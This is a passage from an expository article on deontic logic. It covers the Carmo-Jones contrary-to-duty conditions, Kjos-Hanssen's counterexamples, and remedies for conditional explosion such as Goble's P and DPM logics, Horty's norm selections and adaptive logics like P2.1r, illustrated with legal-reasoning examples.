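Carmo and Jones replied in a 2002 handbook chapter by weakening 5(c) so that it combines two duties only if both can be fulfilled in the context. This blocks the contradiction but leaves the two opposing duties in place. The 2017 derivation about Maria uses neither form of 5(c). According to Kjos-Hanssen, Carmo and Jones had seen in 2002 that 5(b), 5(d) and 5(e) might cause problems together. They still kept all three in the system they published in 2013.

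Carmo and Jones drop 5(d) in the latest version of their system, *Carmo and Jones' logic for contrary-to-duty obligations revised* (2022). They keep 5(a), 5(b), the weak form of 5(c), and 5(e), and add 5(f) and 5(g), according to *Deontic.Canonical*, part of the documentation for Kjos-Hanssen's computer-checked proofs. *Deontic.Basic* shows that 5(f) already followed from 5(a) through 5(d), and 5(g) from 5(b) through 5(e), so without 5(d) Carmo and Jones had to state both separately.

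They conjectured that these conditions no longer lead to conditional explosion, and supported this with an example that has four situations. The example violates 5(e), but *Deontic.Canonical* proves the conjecture using models in which certain situations are ideal. In a context that includes some of these, a proposition is obligatory if it holds in exactly those ideal situations. Nothing is obligatory in a context that includes none of them.

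These models avoid the explosion, but they contain no contrary-to-duty obligations. If keeping the promise is the ideal, Maria has no duties once she has broken it, not even to apologise. Adding a second-best set of situations as the standard for when the ideal is out of reach could provide such duties, but *Deontic.Canonical* proves that models of this form generally violate 5(f).

*Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018) describes the first theorem prover for a Carmo-Jones logic. The prover predates the 2022 revision, so anyone who reuses it should check which conditions it assumes.

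### A student who misses the top grade

The 2022 revision still has a serious fault, which Kjos-Hanssen reported in April 2026. In the example, James is taking an exam graded A, B, C, D or F, from best to worst. The derivation needs only two modest statements to start, and its letters stand for these grades.

1. Given A or B, the grade ought to be A.
2. Given C or D, the grade ought to be C.
3. Given A or B, it ought to be A or C, from line 1 by 5(b). C is impossible in this context, so mentioning it changes nothing.
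4. Given C or D, it ought to be A or C, from line 2 by 5(b). Here A is impossible.
5. Given A, B, C or D, it ought to be A or C, from lines 3 and 4 by 5(f).
6. Given B, C or D, it ought to be A or C, from line 5 by 5(e). C is still possible.
7. Given B, C or D, it ought to be C, from line 6 by 5(b).

James has missed an A, and he now ought to get a C even though he could get a B. Kjos-Hanssen also gives a marriage example. James would most like to marry Alice, would be quite happy with her sister Beatrice, and would rather stay single than marry Deirdre. He can't marry Alice, so by the same reasoning he ought to stay single.

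This is less extreme than full conditional explosion, because it doesn't make every unrelated act obligatory. It applies a duty meant for bad circumstances in better ones. But the pattern is common in regulations. Suppose a firm must report a data breach as early as possible, and a programmer enters two norms: if the firm reports on Monday or Tuesday, it ought to report on Monday, and if it reports on Wednesday or Thursday, it ought to report on Wednesday. When the firm misses Monday, the program derives an obligation to wait until Wednesday, even though the firm could still report on Tuesday.

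Adding the missing comparison, "given Tuesday or Wednesday, it ought to be Tuesday", doesn't help, because the earlier norms still imply, by another use of 5(e), that given Tuesday or Wednesday it ought to be Wednesday. The program now derives two duties that conflict, although the regulation contains no such conflict. It won't report a contradiction, because the weak form of 5(c) prevents it from combining the two duties.

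### Why it is not enough that a duty is still possible

Both derivations go wrong at the step where 5(e) carries a duty containing "or" into a narrower context. That duty was acceptable only because of its better alternative. "A or C" was a reasonable demand while James could get an A, and "keep the promise or dance" was harmless while Maria could keep the promise. Narrowing the context removes the better alternative, but 5(e) still carries the duty over because it requires only that some way of fulfilling it remains.

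Under the ranking account, by contrast, a duty is guaranteed to carry over only if some of the best situations remain possible. When James can no longer get an A, none of those situations is possible, so we turn to the best remaining one. In that situation he gets a B, which doesn't satisfy "A or C", so the duty lapses. In Maria's case, we can't use the ranking account to draw any conclusion about dancing unless someone has ranked the situations in which she breaks the promise.

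Prakken and Sergot argued that a logic of violated duties needs a ranking of situations. Carmo and Jones concluded that it doesn't, and conjectured that the key is knowing what is settled. The two derivations count against relying on settledness alone. In both cases, what was settled was clear, but the conditions still selected the wrong duty because they didn't record that a B is better than a C.

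### What the 1997 conditions can describe

Kjos-Hanssen's 2026 paper also determines exactly what the original system can express. It considers 5(a) to 5(e), with the strong form of 5(c) and finitely many situations. There are only three kinds of model:

- Nothing is obligatory in any context.
- In each context, the only obligatory propositions are those that are true in every situation of that context, so nobody can violate them.
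- There is one forbidden situation, and the only real duty is to avoid it.

Conditional explosion explains most of this result. Suppose the same duty could be violated in two different situations. After a violation, conditional explosion would make it obligatory to be in the first situation and also obligatory to be in the second. The strong form of 5(c) would combine these into an impossible duty, contradicting 5(a). So a given duty can be violated in only one situation. Two duties also can't forbid different situations, because 5(c) would combine them into one duty that could be violated in two ways.

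This restriction is severe because a situation is a complete description of how things turn out. A duty not to go to war fits the system only if the model contains exactly one situation with a war. Maria's promise doesn't fit at all, because she can break it with or without dancing. Worse, a system meant for contrary-to-duty obligations can't contain any real ones, because once the single forbidden situation has come about, no choice is left for a further duty to apply to.

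The conditions are not contradictory, since all three kinds of model satisfy them. The system would therefore have passed a consistency check. A builder should also check that the intended norms have a model in which each duty can be violated in several ways, some better than others. Kjos-Hanssen leaves open whether a similar classification exists for the systems with the weak form of 5(c). The weaker form does allow more, including conflicts such as James having promised to marry both Alice and Beatrice.

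### Two notions of obligation

In 2017, Kjos-Hanssen argued that 5(d) and 5(e) describe two different notions of obligation. Both notions start from a function that picks out the ideal situations in each context. For James, the ideal given A, B, C or D is an A, and the ideal given B, C or D is a B.

A proposition is weakly obligatory in a context if it is true in all the ideal situations there. It may also be true in other situations, so a weak obligation can be undemanding. A proposition is strongly obligatory if it is true in all the ideal situations in the context and in no others there. While James can still get an A, "A or C" is weakly obligatory but not strongly obligatory.

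*Deontic.Canonical* checks the conditions for models with a best and a second-best set of situations, using each notion in turn.

| Condition | Weak obligation | Strong obligation |
|---|---|---|
| 5(a), 5(b) and 5(c) | holds | holds |
| 5(d) | holds | can fail |
| 5(e) | can fail | holds |
| 5(f) | holds | can fail |
| 5(g) | can fail | holds |

Weak and strong obligation block the exam derivation at different lines. For weak obligation, line 5 is correct but line 6 is not, because "A or C" is false if James gets a B. For strong obligation, line 5 fails, because a C satisfies "A or C" without being ideal. The derivation about Maria stops at line 4 for weak obligation and at line 3 for strong obligation. The 2022 revision allows the exam derivation because it combines 5(e) and 5(g), which suit strong obligation, with 5(f), which suits weak obligation.

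For weak obligation, Kjos-Hanssen replaces 5(e) with a condition on the ideal situations themselves. If a narrower context still contains any of them, those are exactly the ideal situations there. The idea is that "standards of perfection should only be relaxed when absolutely necessary". This is close to the ranking account, and the function produces a ranking in which one situation is at least as desirable as another if it is ideal in every context where the other is.

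For most purposes a program needs weak obligation. If the firm ought to erase a record and file its accounts, erasing the record is only weakly obligatory, because erasing it without filing is not ideal. A context has essentially one strong obligation, which describes everything the firm ought to do there, so a programmer can't enter separate norms as strong obligations. Strong obligation could still be useful for checking a complete plan. Weak obligation has the drawbacks of inheritance, including Ross's paradox, so a planner should not treat every derived duty as a task.

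The repair doesn't settle how to combine ideal and actual duties. In Chisholm's example, we want to say both that the man ought to tell his neighbours and that he ought not to. Jaap Hage, in a 2000 book review that Kjos-Hanssen quotes, says that one intuition concerns what would ideally be the case and the other what someone ought to do in the real world, and that the two are hard to reconcile in one logic.

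Kjos-Hanssen takes Hage to think the whole task impossible, but in the quoted passage Hage makes an exception for logics that handle the two kinds of reasoning in separate parts, and gives Carmo and Jones's system as an example. The faults in 5(d) and 5(e) don't count against that separation, because both derivations take place entirely within ob and don't depend on which context is ideal and which is actual. A builder could keep the two contexts and replace the conditions on ob with those for weak obligation. The program would then label each answer as ideal or actual, so that the neighbours don't receive a message based on a visit that won't happen.

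However, neither notion can represent a conflict, because every non-empty context has at least one ideal situation, in which all its obligations are fulfilled. If a tax statute requires a firm to keep a record that the data regulation requires it to erase, no choice of ideal situations makes both duties true.

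## Limiting which obligations may be joined

A logic can represent the conflict between the tax statute and the data regulation by giving each source of norms its own set of ideal situations. The firm keeps the record in every situation that is ideal under the tax statute, and erases it in every situation that is ideal under the data regulation. Both duties then hold, but neither source requires the firm to both keep and erase the record. Remedies that give up or restrict aggregation build on this idea.

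### Dropping aggregation altogether

In Goble's logic P (the name has nothing to do with permission), O(A) is true if at least one source requires A, meaning that A holds in all of that source's ideal situations. Every source has at least one ideal situation. This settles which of the standard rules survive:

- Inheritance holds. If A is true throughout a source's ideal situations, so is everything that A entails.
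- Nothing impossible is obligatory, and every logical truth is.
- Aggregation fails, because one source may require A and another B, while none requires both.
- The no-conflict axiom fails for the same reason.

Goble shows in his chapter in Gabbay and colleagues' handbook that a logic with full inheritance needs both halves of the second item. If a single impossible act were obligatory, inheritance would make everything obligatory. If some logical truth were not obligatory, nothing could be, because every duty entails that truth. Everything would then be permitted.

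P avoids explosion. Neither the tax statute nor the data regulation mentions the colour of the lobby, so each has some ideal situations with a green lobby and some without. Painting the lobby green is therefore neither obligatory nor forbidden. Goble proved that P is also the weaker logic produced by the ranking semantics in which some situations may be incomparable.

However, the Smith inference fails in P. In the situations that are ideal by law, Smith fights or performs alternative service. In those that are ideal by his conscience, he doesn't fight, but in some of them he doesn't serve either. So neither source requires him to serve. More generally, given a list of duties that are each possible to fulfil, P derives only duties that are logical truths or that follow from a single duty on the list. A program based on P could not combine even two sections of the same statute, because the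 formula O(A) doesn't record which source A came from.

### Marking the duties that every source supports

One way to recover some joining is to add a stronger operator. *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part II* (Goble 2004) distinguishes two senses of "ought" by using several rankings of situations, one for each normative source. O(A) still means that at least one source requires A. Let O-all(A) mean that every source does. Standard deontic logic, including aggregation, holds for O-all. A further rule allows us to infer O(B) from O-all(if A, then B) and O(A).

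If every source requires Smith to fight or serve, and his conscience requires him not to fight, the linking rule gives O(serve), because in every situation that is ideal by his conscience, Smith fights or serves but doesn't fight.

Meheus and colleagues read O as prima facie obligation and O-all as all-things-considered obligation. They also use O-all to state what is impossible, so they write the case of the two drowning twins as O(save the first), O(save the second) and O-all(not save both). The linking rule then derives a duty not to save the first twin and a duty not to save the second. Writing down these direct conflicts from the start would omit the reason for them, which is that the agent can't save both. The two operators also give Yilmaz's case a consistent translation. His religion's ban on alcohol becomes O(not drink), and his country's permission becomes "not O-all(not drink)",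 since at least one source doesn't forbid drinking.

The drawback is that the drafter has to decide which duties get the stronger operator. If the drafter gives it to both the duty to erase and the duty to keep, the program derives a contradiction. If the drafter never uses it, to avoid this, the program is left with only P. Meheus and colleagues object that the user has to find the conflicts by hand, and Strasser and colleagues make the same objection to permitted inheritance.

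### Joining only pairs that fit together

The logic could instead join two duties automatically whenever it is possible to fulfil both, a rule called consistent aggregation. But as the example about honouring one's father or mother showed, this rule makes every consistent sentence obligatory after a conflict, because inheritance can weaken one of the conflicting duties until it is compatible with the other.

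Permitted aggregation is a stricter rule, which joins two duties only if it is permitted to fulfil both. Start from O(E) and O(not-E), and let B be something permitted, such as painting the lobby:

1. O(E or B), from O(E) by inheritance.
2. O(not-E or B), from O(not-E) by inheritance.
3. O(B), from lines 1 and 2 by permitted aggregation. "(E or B) and (not-E or B)" is equivalent to B, which is permitted.

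The firm is now obliged to do everything it is permitted to do. Bob's three birthday promises lead to the same result with one more step. If B is any permitted act, weakening the first two promises gives "invite John or B" and "invite Peter or B", which combine into "invite both, or B". This combination is permitted because B is. Joining it with the weakened third promise, "don't invite both, or B", makes B obligatory.

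The only fact about permission that the derivation uses is that B meets the condition for joining. Goble therefore concludes, as Meheus and colleagues report, that if a rule joins two duties whenever their combined content meets some condition, then after a conflict every sentence that meets the condition becomes obligatory. For example, if the program joins duties only when the firm can afford to carry out the combination, a conflict obliges the firm to do everything it can afford. The result assumes full inheritance and a condition that treats logically equivalent sentences alike. A builder can therefore also avoid it by restricting inheritance, which is the basis of another family of remedies.

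Meheus and colleagues conclude that whether two duties may be joined has to depend on the whole set of obligations and their consequences. Permitted aggregation also requires user input, since it derives Smith's duty to serve only after someone adds that he is permitted to serve without fighting.

### Joining subsets of the stated norms

In John Horty's method, which develops an idea of van Fraassen's, O(A) holds if some consistent selection of the norms actually issued entails A. "Fight or serve" and "do not fight" are consistent, and together they entail that Smith serves. "Erase" and "do not erase" are inconsistent, so the program can use only one at a time, and neither is about the lobby. The derivations above fail because they join another duty to "erase or paint", which nobody issued.

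The method therefore depends on keeping issued norms and derived duties apart. In most reasoning, one can add a conclusion to the premises without changing what follows. Here, a duty to erase or paint follows from the norm to erase, but if we enter that duty as a further norm, "do not erase" and "erase or paint" form a consistent selection that entails painting, and the explosion returns. A program must not store its conclusions in the same list as the norms. A user who enters a lawyer's summary of a statute as if it were the statute can cause the same problem. Goble adds that people often hear of a duty without knowing whether anyone issued it in that form, in which case the method gives them little guidance.

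The results also depend on how the drafter divided up the norms. Johnson's duties were (1) to pay taxes and either fight or serve, (2) not to pay taxes and not to fight, and (3) to pay taxes or donate. We can enter these as three norms, or split the first two at "and" to make five. A more cautious version of the method accepts a duty only if every largest possible consistent selection of norms entails it.

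| | Some consistent selection entails it | Every largest consistent selection entails it |
|---|---|---|
| Three norms, as stated | donate, but not serve | neither |
| Five norms, after splitting | serve and donate | serve, but not donate |

Only the bottom right cell has the answers that Meheus and colleagues want. They object to getting these answers by splitting the three norms into five, because each of the three may come from a different source and the list of five no longer shows this. The cautious version also drops both duties in a plain conflict, so the firm would have no duty either to erase or to keep.

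Goble describes a variation, suggested by Horty, in which the program automatically splits norms at "and". This brings back the duty to notify both sets of parents, which had led Horty to keep norms whole. It can also bring back unrelated duties. "Erase" is logically equivalent to "(erase or paint) and (erase or not paint)", so if a tool has rewritten the norm in this form, splitting adds "erase or paint" to the list. Combined with "do not erase", this again gives the firm a duty to paint.

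### Joining first and weakening afterwards

Van der Torre and Tan keep both consistent aggregation and inheritance but fix their order. The program may join duties only before it starts weakening them. Smith's duty to serve still follows, because the program can join his two norms into "serve and do not fight" and then drop the second part. This order blocks the explosion, because its derivation weakens "erase" to "erase or paint" before joining.

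The logic enforces this order with one operator for each phase and a rule that turns a first-phase duty into a second-phase duty but never the reverse. Goble shows that, when the norms enter as first-phase duties, this method derives the same duties as joining consistent selections in the less cautious version. It therefore gives the same results for Johnson, including the unwanted duty to donate.

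The two phases are more useful for conditional obligations. Take Forrester's puzzle from 1984, in which Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if he does, he ought to kill him gently:

1. O(not kill) and O(kill gently | kill). These are the norms.
2. O(not kill gently), from O(not kill) by inheritance, since killing gently is killing.
3. O(not kill gently | kill), from line 2 by strengthening the antecedent. Smith can still fulfil this duty by killing Jones violently.

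Line 3 conflicts with the second norm. The fault is the same as with Maria's broken promise, where weakening a duty made it possible to fulfil after the violation. Van der Torre and Tan put strengthening in the first phase, so line 3 can't come after line 2. The original duty not to kill can't carry over either, because it is impossible to fulfil once Smith kills.

Chisholm's man ought to go and help his neighbours and, if he goes, to tell them he is coming. In the first phase, this gives him a duty to go and tell. In the second phase, that duty weakens to a duty to tell, which can no longer be carried over to the case in which he stays at home. Parent and van der Torre's repair, which kept "go and tell" together, worked only without inheritance, whereas the two-phase approach allows inheritance as a last step.

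Goble objects that ordinary speakers use one "ought" throughout Smith's case, and that the inference is invalid if we use the same operator, whichever it is, for the premises and the conclusion. This matters more for an account of what "ought" means than for a program, which can follow the prescribed order. Adding another norm causes a more practical problem. If we add the norm that Smith ought to enrol in a course if he serves, the program can't join it to the conclusion that he ought to serve. It has to go back and join it to the two original norms.

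### How an adaptive logic joins duties by default

All these methods fix in advance which duties, or which steps, the program may combine. An adaptive logic, as Batens (2001) defines it in *A General Characterization of Adaptive Logics*, instead adapts to the premises it is applied to. Straßer's version for conditional obligations, for example, withdraws a general ban when there is an exception. Meheus and colleagues use the same technique for aggregation in a logic called P2.1r. There, the program treats every duty as supported by all sources, and so may join it with others, unless the premises show otherwise.

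An adaptive logic has three parts:

- The base logic contains the rules whose results the program never withdraws. In P2.1r, this is the extension of P with both O and O-all.
- The abnormalities are statements that the program assumes to be false until it proves otherwise. Here, A is abnormal if some source requires it but not every source does, that is, if O(A) is true and O-all(A) is false.
- The strategy says what to do when the premises prove that at least one of several abnormalities is true but not which one. P2.1r uses a cautious strategy called reliability, which treats all of them as suspect.

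If the program has derived O(A), then either O-all(A) is true or A is abnormal. The program may add O-all(A) on a conditional line, under the assumption that A is normal. Anything derived from this line carries the same assumption. If the program later proves, without any assumptions, that A is abnormal, it marks every line that depends on A being normal. A marked line no longer counts as derived, but it stays in the proof and the program may unmark it later.

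### The Johnson example

Johnson's three norms show how this works. The last column lists what each line assumes to be normal.

| Line | Statement | Source | Assumed normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(pay and (fight or serve)) | norm | |
| 2 | O(not pay and not fight) | norm | |
| 3 | O(pay or donate) | norm | |
| 4 | O(fight or serve) | 1 | |
| 5 | O(not fight) | 2 | |
| 6 | O(pay) | 1 | |
| 7 | O(not pay) | 2 | |
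| 8 | O-all(not fight) | 5 | not fight |
| 9 | O-all(fight or serve) | 4 | fight; serve; fight or serve |
| 10 | O-all(serve) | 8, 9 | everything assumed in lines 8 and 9 |
| 11 | O-all(pay) | 6 | pay |
| 12 | O(pay), but not O-all(pay) | 6, 7 | |

Lines 4 to 7 use only inheritance, which the base logic allows. Lines 8 and 9 promote two of these duties to O-all. Since O-all obeys standard deontic logic, the program can combine them in line 10 and conclude that Johnson ought to serve.

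Line 11 repeats this step for the duty to pay taxes. But if every source required Johnson to pay, the source that requires him not to pay would require him both to pay and not to pay, which the base logic excludes. So line 12 follows without assumptions, and the program marks line 11.

The derivation of a duty to donate fails for the same reason. To derive it from line 3, the program would have to promote "pay or donate" to O-all, which assumes that "pay" is normal, and line 12 has refuted that assumption. Nothing refutes the assumptions behind line 10, so Johnson still ought to serve. The program reached this result without anyone splitting the norms or saying which were safe.

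Now suppose that Johnson's girlfriend persuades him that he ought not to perform alternative service. The proof continues:

| Line | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | O(not serve) | new norm |
| 14 | "not fight" or "not serve" is abnormal | 1, 2, 13 |
| 15 | "fight", "serve" or "fight or serve" is abnormal | 1, 2, 13 |

Line 14 holds because the sources can't all forbid both fighting and serving when one of them requires Johnson to do one or the other. It doesn't determine which prohibition lacks general support, so the reliability strategy treats both as unreliable, and the program marks lines 8 and 10. It also marks line 9 because of line 15. Lines 4, 5 and 13 remain, so Johnson still has prima facie duties to fight or serve, not to fight, and not to serve, but the program no longer combines them. Goble criticised this behaviour in the extended Smith case.

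A program can also withdraw a conclusion without receiving any new norm. If it had stopped at line 11, it would have reported that Johnson ought, all things considered, to pay his taxes. Meheus and colleagues therefore distinguish what a proof has derived so far from what it has finally derived. A conclusion is final if, whenever some continuation of the proof marks its line, a further continuation unmarks it. They also give an equivalent definition, under which a conclusion is final if it is true in every model of the norms in which every abnormality is one that the premises make suspect. A program needs to establish one of these conditions before it acts on a conclusion, because a line that is unmarked now may be marked later.

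### Why the choice of abnormalities matters

If any sentence could count as abnormal, the logic would be simpler, but one conflict would disable aggregation everywhere. Suppose that the firm must erase a record, must not erase it, and must file its accounts. By inheritance, the duty not to erase gives a duty to "not erase or not file". If every source required this and also required filing, every source would require the firm not to erase, but one source requires it to erase. So either "file" or "not erase or not file" would be abnormal. The reliability strategy would treat both as unreliable, and the program could no longer join the duty to file accounts with any other duty, although nothing conflicts with it. Meheus and colleagues call such a system a flip-flop logic, because it behaves like standard deontic logic without conflicts and like P with even one.

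They avoid this by counting abnormalities mainly for simple sentences and their negations, such as "file" and "not erase". A sentence with "or" counts only if O-all fails for it and none of its parts is abnormal. In the firm's case, "not erase" is already abnormal, so "not erase or not file" adds no abnormality and gives no reason to doubt the obligation to file.

The same treatment of "or" stops the explosion. From the duty to erase, the program can still derive a duty to erase or paint. If it could promote this derived duty to O-all, the linking rule and the duty not to erase would give a duty to paint. But the promotion depends on the assumption that "erase" is normal, which the conflict contradicts.

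P2.1r also handles conflicts among more than two duties, such as Bob's three birthday promises: to invite John, to invite Peter, and not to invite both. The program proves that at least one of the first two is abnormal, but not which one, and treats both as suspect. The third promise also lacks general support, so all three remain prima facie duties. The program keeps the information that the problem concerns all three promises, rather than reducing it to a direct conflict about inviting John.

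P2.1r meets the stronger criterion for agreement with standard deontic logic, and also avoids the partial explosions that defeated consistent and permitted aggregation.

### What P2.1r leaves unsolved

In the twins example, P2.1r does not derive an all-things-considered duty to save one twin or the other. Meheus and colleagues say that a simple extension adds it. Without that extension, a rescue robot would derive a prima facie duty to save each twin but no all-things-considered duty to save either.

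Goble objects more generally that adaptive logics treat conflicts as abnormal, when conflicts are an ordinary part of life. In P2.1r, O(erase) leads by default to O-all(erase), which implies that no source requires the firm not to erase. This conclusion is false if the program has the data regulation but not yet the tax statute. The same conclusion follows in standard deontic logic, and so in any system that agrees with it on conflict-free premises. The default is therefore risky unless the collection of norms is complete. A builder could reduce the risk by having the program report such conclusions as assumptions about the norms entered so far.

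The second operator may be unnecessary. Meheus and colleagues tried to build a suitable logic on P alone but could not find abnormalities that worked. Goble later defined some in his chapter in Gabbay and colleagues' handbook. He counts it as abnormal if two duties fail to combine, or if there is a conflict about any part of the sentences involved. The resulting logic uses a single "ought" and accounts for all his everyday arguments. However, equivalent sentences can have different parts, so the condition on a step can depend on the wording of the duties. Adaptive deontic logics now have their own chapter in the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems, Volume 2* (2021).

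P2.1r still explodes if the premises contain both O(A) and its plain denial, "not O(A)". This can happen when one legal database records that some source requires the firm to report a breach and another records that no source does. Sometimes the problem is only a poor translation. If the second entry means only that one particular statute doesn't require a report, the drafter can write "not O-all(report)", which is compatible with O(report). But if the databases do conflict over whether the duty exists, the premises are contradictory, and everything follows from them in the classical base logic.

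Meheus and colleagues say that such cases require a paraconsistent negation outside the obligation operators, under which a contradiction does not entail everything. Beirlaen, Straßer and Meheus published a later adaptive logic of this general kind in 2013, for conflicts between normative statements. Extending such a negation to the contents of duties would threaten the Smith inference again. If "Smith fights" could be both true and false, then "Smith fights or serves" and "Smith does not fight" could both be true even though he doesn't serve. An adaptive logic can still allow the inference to "Smith serves" by default, and withdraw it where the premises prove a contradiction about fighting.

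## Limiting what an obligation may be weakened to

The explosion from O(E) and O(not-E) requires inheritance as well as aggregation. A designer can therefore prevent it by restricting what follows from a single obligation, while leaving the rules for combining obligations mostly unchanged.

Removing inheritance entirely makes a logic too weak. In *Prima Facie Norms, Normative Conflicts, and Dilemmas* (2013), the handbook chapter that scored 21 systems, Goble considers a logic with only aggregation and replacement of equivalents. It combines Smith's two norms into a duty to serve and not fight, but can't derive O(serve) from that duty. Adding a rule that infers O(B) from O(if A, then B) and O(A) recovers O(serve), since "fight or serve" is equivalent to "if not fight, then serve". But the rule gives strange results when norms conflict. "Erase" is equivalent to "if not erase, then erase and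 paint", so O(E) and O(not-E) together give the firm a duty to erase the record and paint the lobby. Even with this rule, Jones, who ought to tell a joke and sing a song, has no duty to tell a joke.

Another idea is to weaken only duties that are possible to fulfil. Erasing is possible and so is not erasing, so the explosion needs only a small detour:

1. O(E or B), from O(E), since E is possible.
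2. O(not-E or B), from O(not-E), since not-E is possible.
3. O(B), from lines 1 and 2 by aggregation and replacement of equivalents.

### Permitted inheritance

In 2004, Goble proposed a stricter condition called permitted inheritance. If A entails B, then O(A) implies O(B), provided that P(A) also holds, meaning that there is no obligation against A.

This stops the detour at line 1, because O(not-E) means that E is not permitted. The original derivation gets further:

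1. O(E) and O(not-E). These are the two norms.
2. O(E and not-E), from line 1 by aggregation.
3. "E and not-E" entails B, by classical logic.
4. O(B) would follow by inheritance, but only if "E and not-E" were permitted.

"E and not-E" is never permitted, because its negation is a logical truth and necessitation makes every logical truth obligatory. Necessitation therefore prevents an impossible obligation from implying other obligations, though in standard deontic logic it seemed to be only a technical convenience.

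Goble called the resulting systems DPM, for deontic logics of permitted distribution ("distribution" is another name for inheritance). They differ in how they treat aggregation. Strasser and colleagues added the variant DPM.2′.

| Logic | When it joins O(A) and O(B) | Can something impossible be obligatory? | Standard deontic logic returns if conflicts are ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPM.1 | always | yes, after any direct conflict | yes |
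| DPM.2 | if "A and B" is permitted | no | no |
| DPM.2′ | if A and B are each permitted | no | yes |

DPM.1 gives up "ought implies can", the principle that nothing impossible is obligatory. If we added the principle to DPM.1, line 2 would contradict it and every formula would follow. DPM.2 and DPM.2′ keep the principle because line 2 cannot be derived in them.

Strasser and colleagues prefer DPM.2′ because it keeps conflicting duties out of every combination. Suppose the firm must erase a record, must not erase it, and must file its accounts, and that it may erase and file together. DPM.2 then derives a duty to erase and file, although the duty to erase is in dispute, whereas DPM.2′ does not. The last column of the table also favours DPM.2′, because the no-conflict axiom supplies P(A) and P(B) whenever A and B are obligatory, and DPM.2′ needs only these to combine the two duties. DPM.2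 needs P(A and B), which the axiom does not supply, so it never recovers full aggregation.

All three logics pass the explosion tests set earlier, including those for consistent sentences, for permitted sentences and for "O(B) or O(not-B)". A small model shows why for DPM.2′. In it, exactly three propositions are obligatory: that the firm erases the record, that it doesn't, and the trivial truth. The first two conflict, so the rules don't allow them to be weakened or joined to anything. The trivial truth entails only itself. The model therefore satisfies every rule of the logic but contains no duty to paint the lobby and no duty to leave it unpainted.

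Ross's paradox remains, since posting the letter is permitted and the duty to post it still weakens to "post or burn".

### Who supplies the permissions

The condition on inheritance applies even when nothing conflicts, and three sets of premises show its effect. Suppose the firm has a duty to erase a record and its backup.

- Given only O(record and backup), a DPM logic does not derive a duty to erase the backup. The absence of a contrary norm from the list is not enough, because the logic needs P(record and backup) as a premise or a conclusion.
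- If the user adds P(record and backup), O(backup) follows.
- Suppose a tax rule elsewhere in the collection requires the firm to keep the record or keep the backup. This is equivalent to a duty not to erase both. If the user has overlooked it and adds the same permission, the premises contain a contradiction, and the program can prove anything at all.

The DPM logics would have tolerated this conflict without the added permission. The explosion occurs because the user adds that permission to derive an ordinary conclusion.

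A careful user might spot the tax rule. Other conflicts are harder to see, as in this illustration of a pattern that Strasser and colleagues analyse. An office must hold an audit on Monday and a training session on Tuesday. It must meet a client on Monday or Tuesday. It must not combine the audit with a client meeting on Monday, or the training with a client meeting on Tuesday. The office can obey any four of these five norms. To let the program weaken the first three, the user adds that the audit, the training and a client meeting on one of the two days are each permitted. DPM.1 then reasons as follows:

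1. O(audit or no Monday meeting), from O(audit) by permitted inheritance.
2. O(no Monday meeting), from line 1 and the norm against combining the two on Monday.
3. O(no Tuesday meeting), by the same steps from the norms about training.
4. O(no meeting on either day), from lines 2 and 3 by aggregation.

Line 4 contradicts the permission to meet the client on one of the days. Each permission looked harmless, and the user would have had to work out lines 1 to 4 beforehand to see that the three could not all hold. Straßer describes the alternative as trial and error, in which the user adds permissions, runs into an explosion and has to start again.

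One advantage of permissions entered by hand is that they remain when new norms are added. If the user adds that Smith may refrain from fighting, DPM.1 derives his duty to serve. If a further norm then forbids him to serve, the program keeps that duty and reports it along with the prohibition. Goble wants this result in the extended Smith case, where adaptive logics withdraw the duty.

In the Roberts case, no choice of permissions yields both expected conclusions, that he ought to register and that he ought to volunteer. Roberts ought to pay taxes and register for national service, and he also ought not to pay taxes but to volunteer. If paying and registering is permitted, the first duty weakens to a duty not to do what the second requires, so what the second requires is not permitted. The user can therefore permit what one duty requires or what the other requires, but not both. Thomas, another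 of Goble's examples, ought to pay taxes and either fight or perform alternative service, and also ought neither to pay taxes nor to fight. Again, the user can't permit what each duty requires, so the program never derives that Thomas ought to perform alternative service.

Goble has become less confident in the approach. In 2009, *Normative Conflicts and The Logic of 'Ought'* rejected several rival logics by three criteria and offered a new logic that met all three. In the handbook chapter, Goble admits to having been more optimistic about the DPM systems then, and finds their restriction ad hoc, with little to recommend it except that it works. The available models don't explain why a conflict over a duty should stop us from drawing out its consequences, because they only restate the rule as a condition on lists of obligatory propositions.

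### Supplying the permissions by default

Strasser and colleagues turn DPM.1 and DPM.2′ into adaptive logics, in which an abnormality is a direct conflict between O(A) and O(not-A). In the DPM logics, if A entails B, then O(A) implies that either O(B) holds or A is in conflict. The program may therefore conclude O(B) on the assumption that A is not in conflict, and nobody has to add P(A).

Straßer gives a short proof for a rescuer who can save only one of two drowning people. Restated for Marcus's twins, the proof in the adaptive version of DPM.1 is as follows.

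| Line | Statement | Source | Assumed free of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(save the first) | norm | |
| 2 | O(save the second) | norm | |
| 3 | O(not save both) | stands in for the fact that this is impossible | |
| 4 | O(save the first or the second) | 1 | save the first |
| 5 | O(save the first or the second) | 2 | save the second |
| 6 | "save the first" or "save the second" is in conflict | 1, 2, 3 | |

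Given line 6, the assumptions behind lines 4 and 5 are in doubt, so under the reliability strategy, which P2.1r uses, the program would withdraw both lines. These logics instead use a bolder strategy, minimal abnormality, under which we assume no more conflicts than the premises require. Line 6 is true if only one of the two duties is in conflict. If it is the first, line 5 stands, and if it is the second, line 4 stands. Either way, the rescuer ought to save one twin or the other. P2.1r needed an extension to get this result. Minimal abnormality has more complicated proofs, and its consequences are harder to compute.

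In the office example, the program assumes the three permissions and then proves that the audit, the training or the client meeting must be in conflict. It withdraws the permissions to avoid a contradiction and keeps a record of the conflict. Robaldo and Pozzato complain that most conflict-tolerant logics make conflicts indistinguishable from other statements, but they count adaptive logics as the exception.

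Both adaptive logics still pass the explosion tests. They also yield the same conclusions as standard deontic logic whenever the premises are consistent in that logic. None of the DPM logics meets this stronger criterion.

Both logics limit what follows from a duty when part of it is disputed. If someone ought to take the train to London and buy a ticket, and also ought not to take the train, neither logic derives a duty to buy a ticket. Strasser and colleagues defend this because a ticket is no use without the journey. But the same limit applies to Roberts, whose duties to register and to volunteer have nothing to do with the taxes. The logics yield only the result that Roberts ought to register or volunteer.

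The paper also reports two faults that are harder to defend. Suppose we add to the train example a separate duty to take the train, which the first norm already seemed to include. The adaptive version of DPM.2′ now derives the duty to buy a ticket. The conflict over taking the train has become explicit and explains the whole clash, so the program no longer treats the combined duty as suspect. A user can therefore change the outcome by entering part of a norm a second time.

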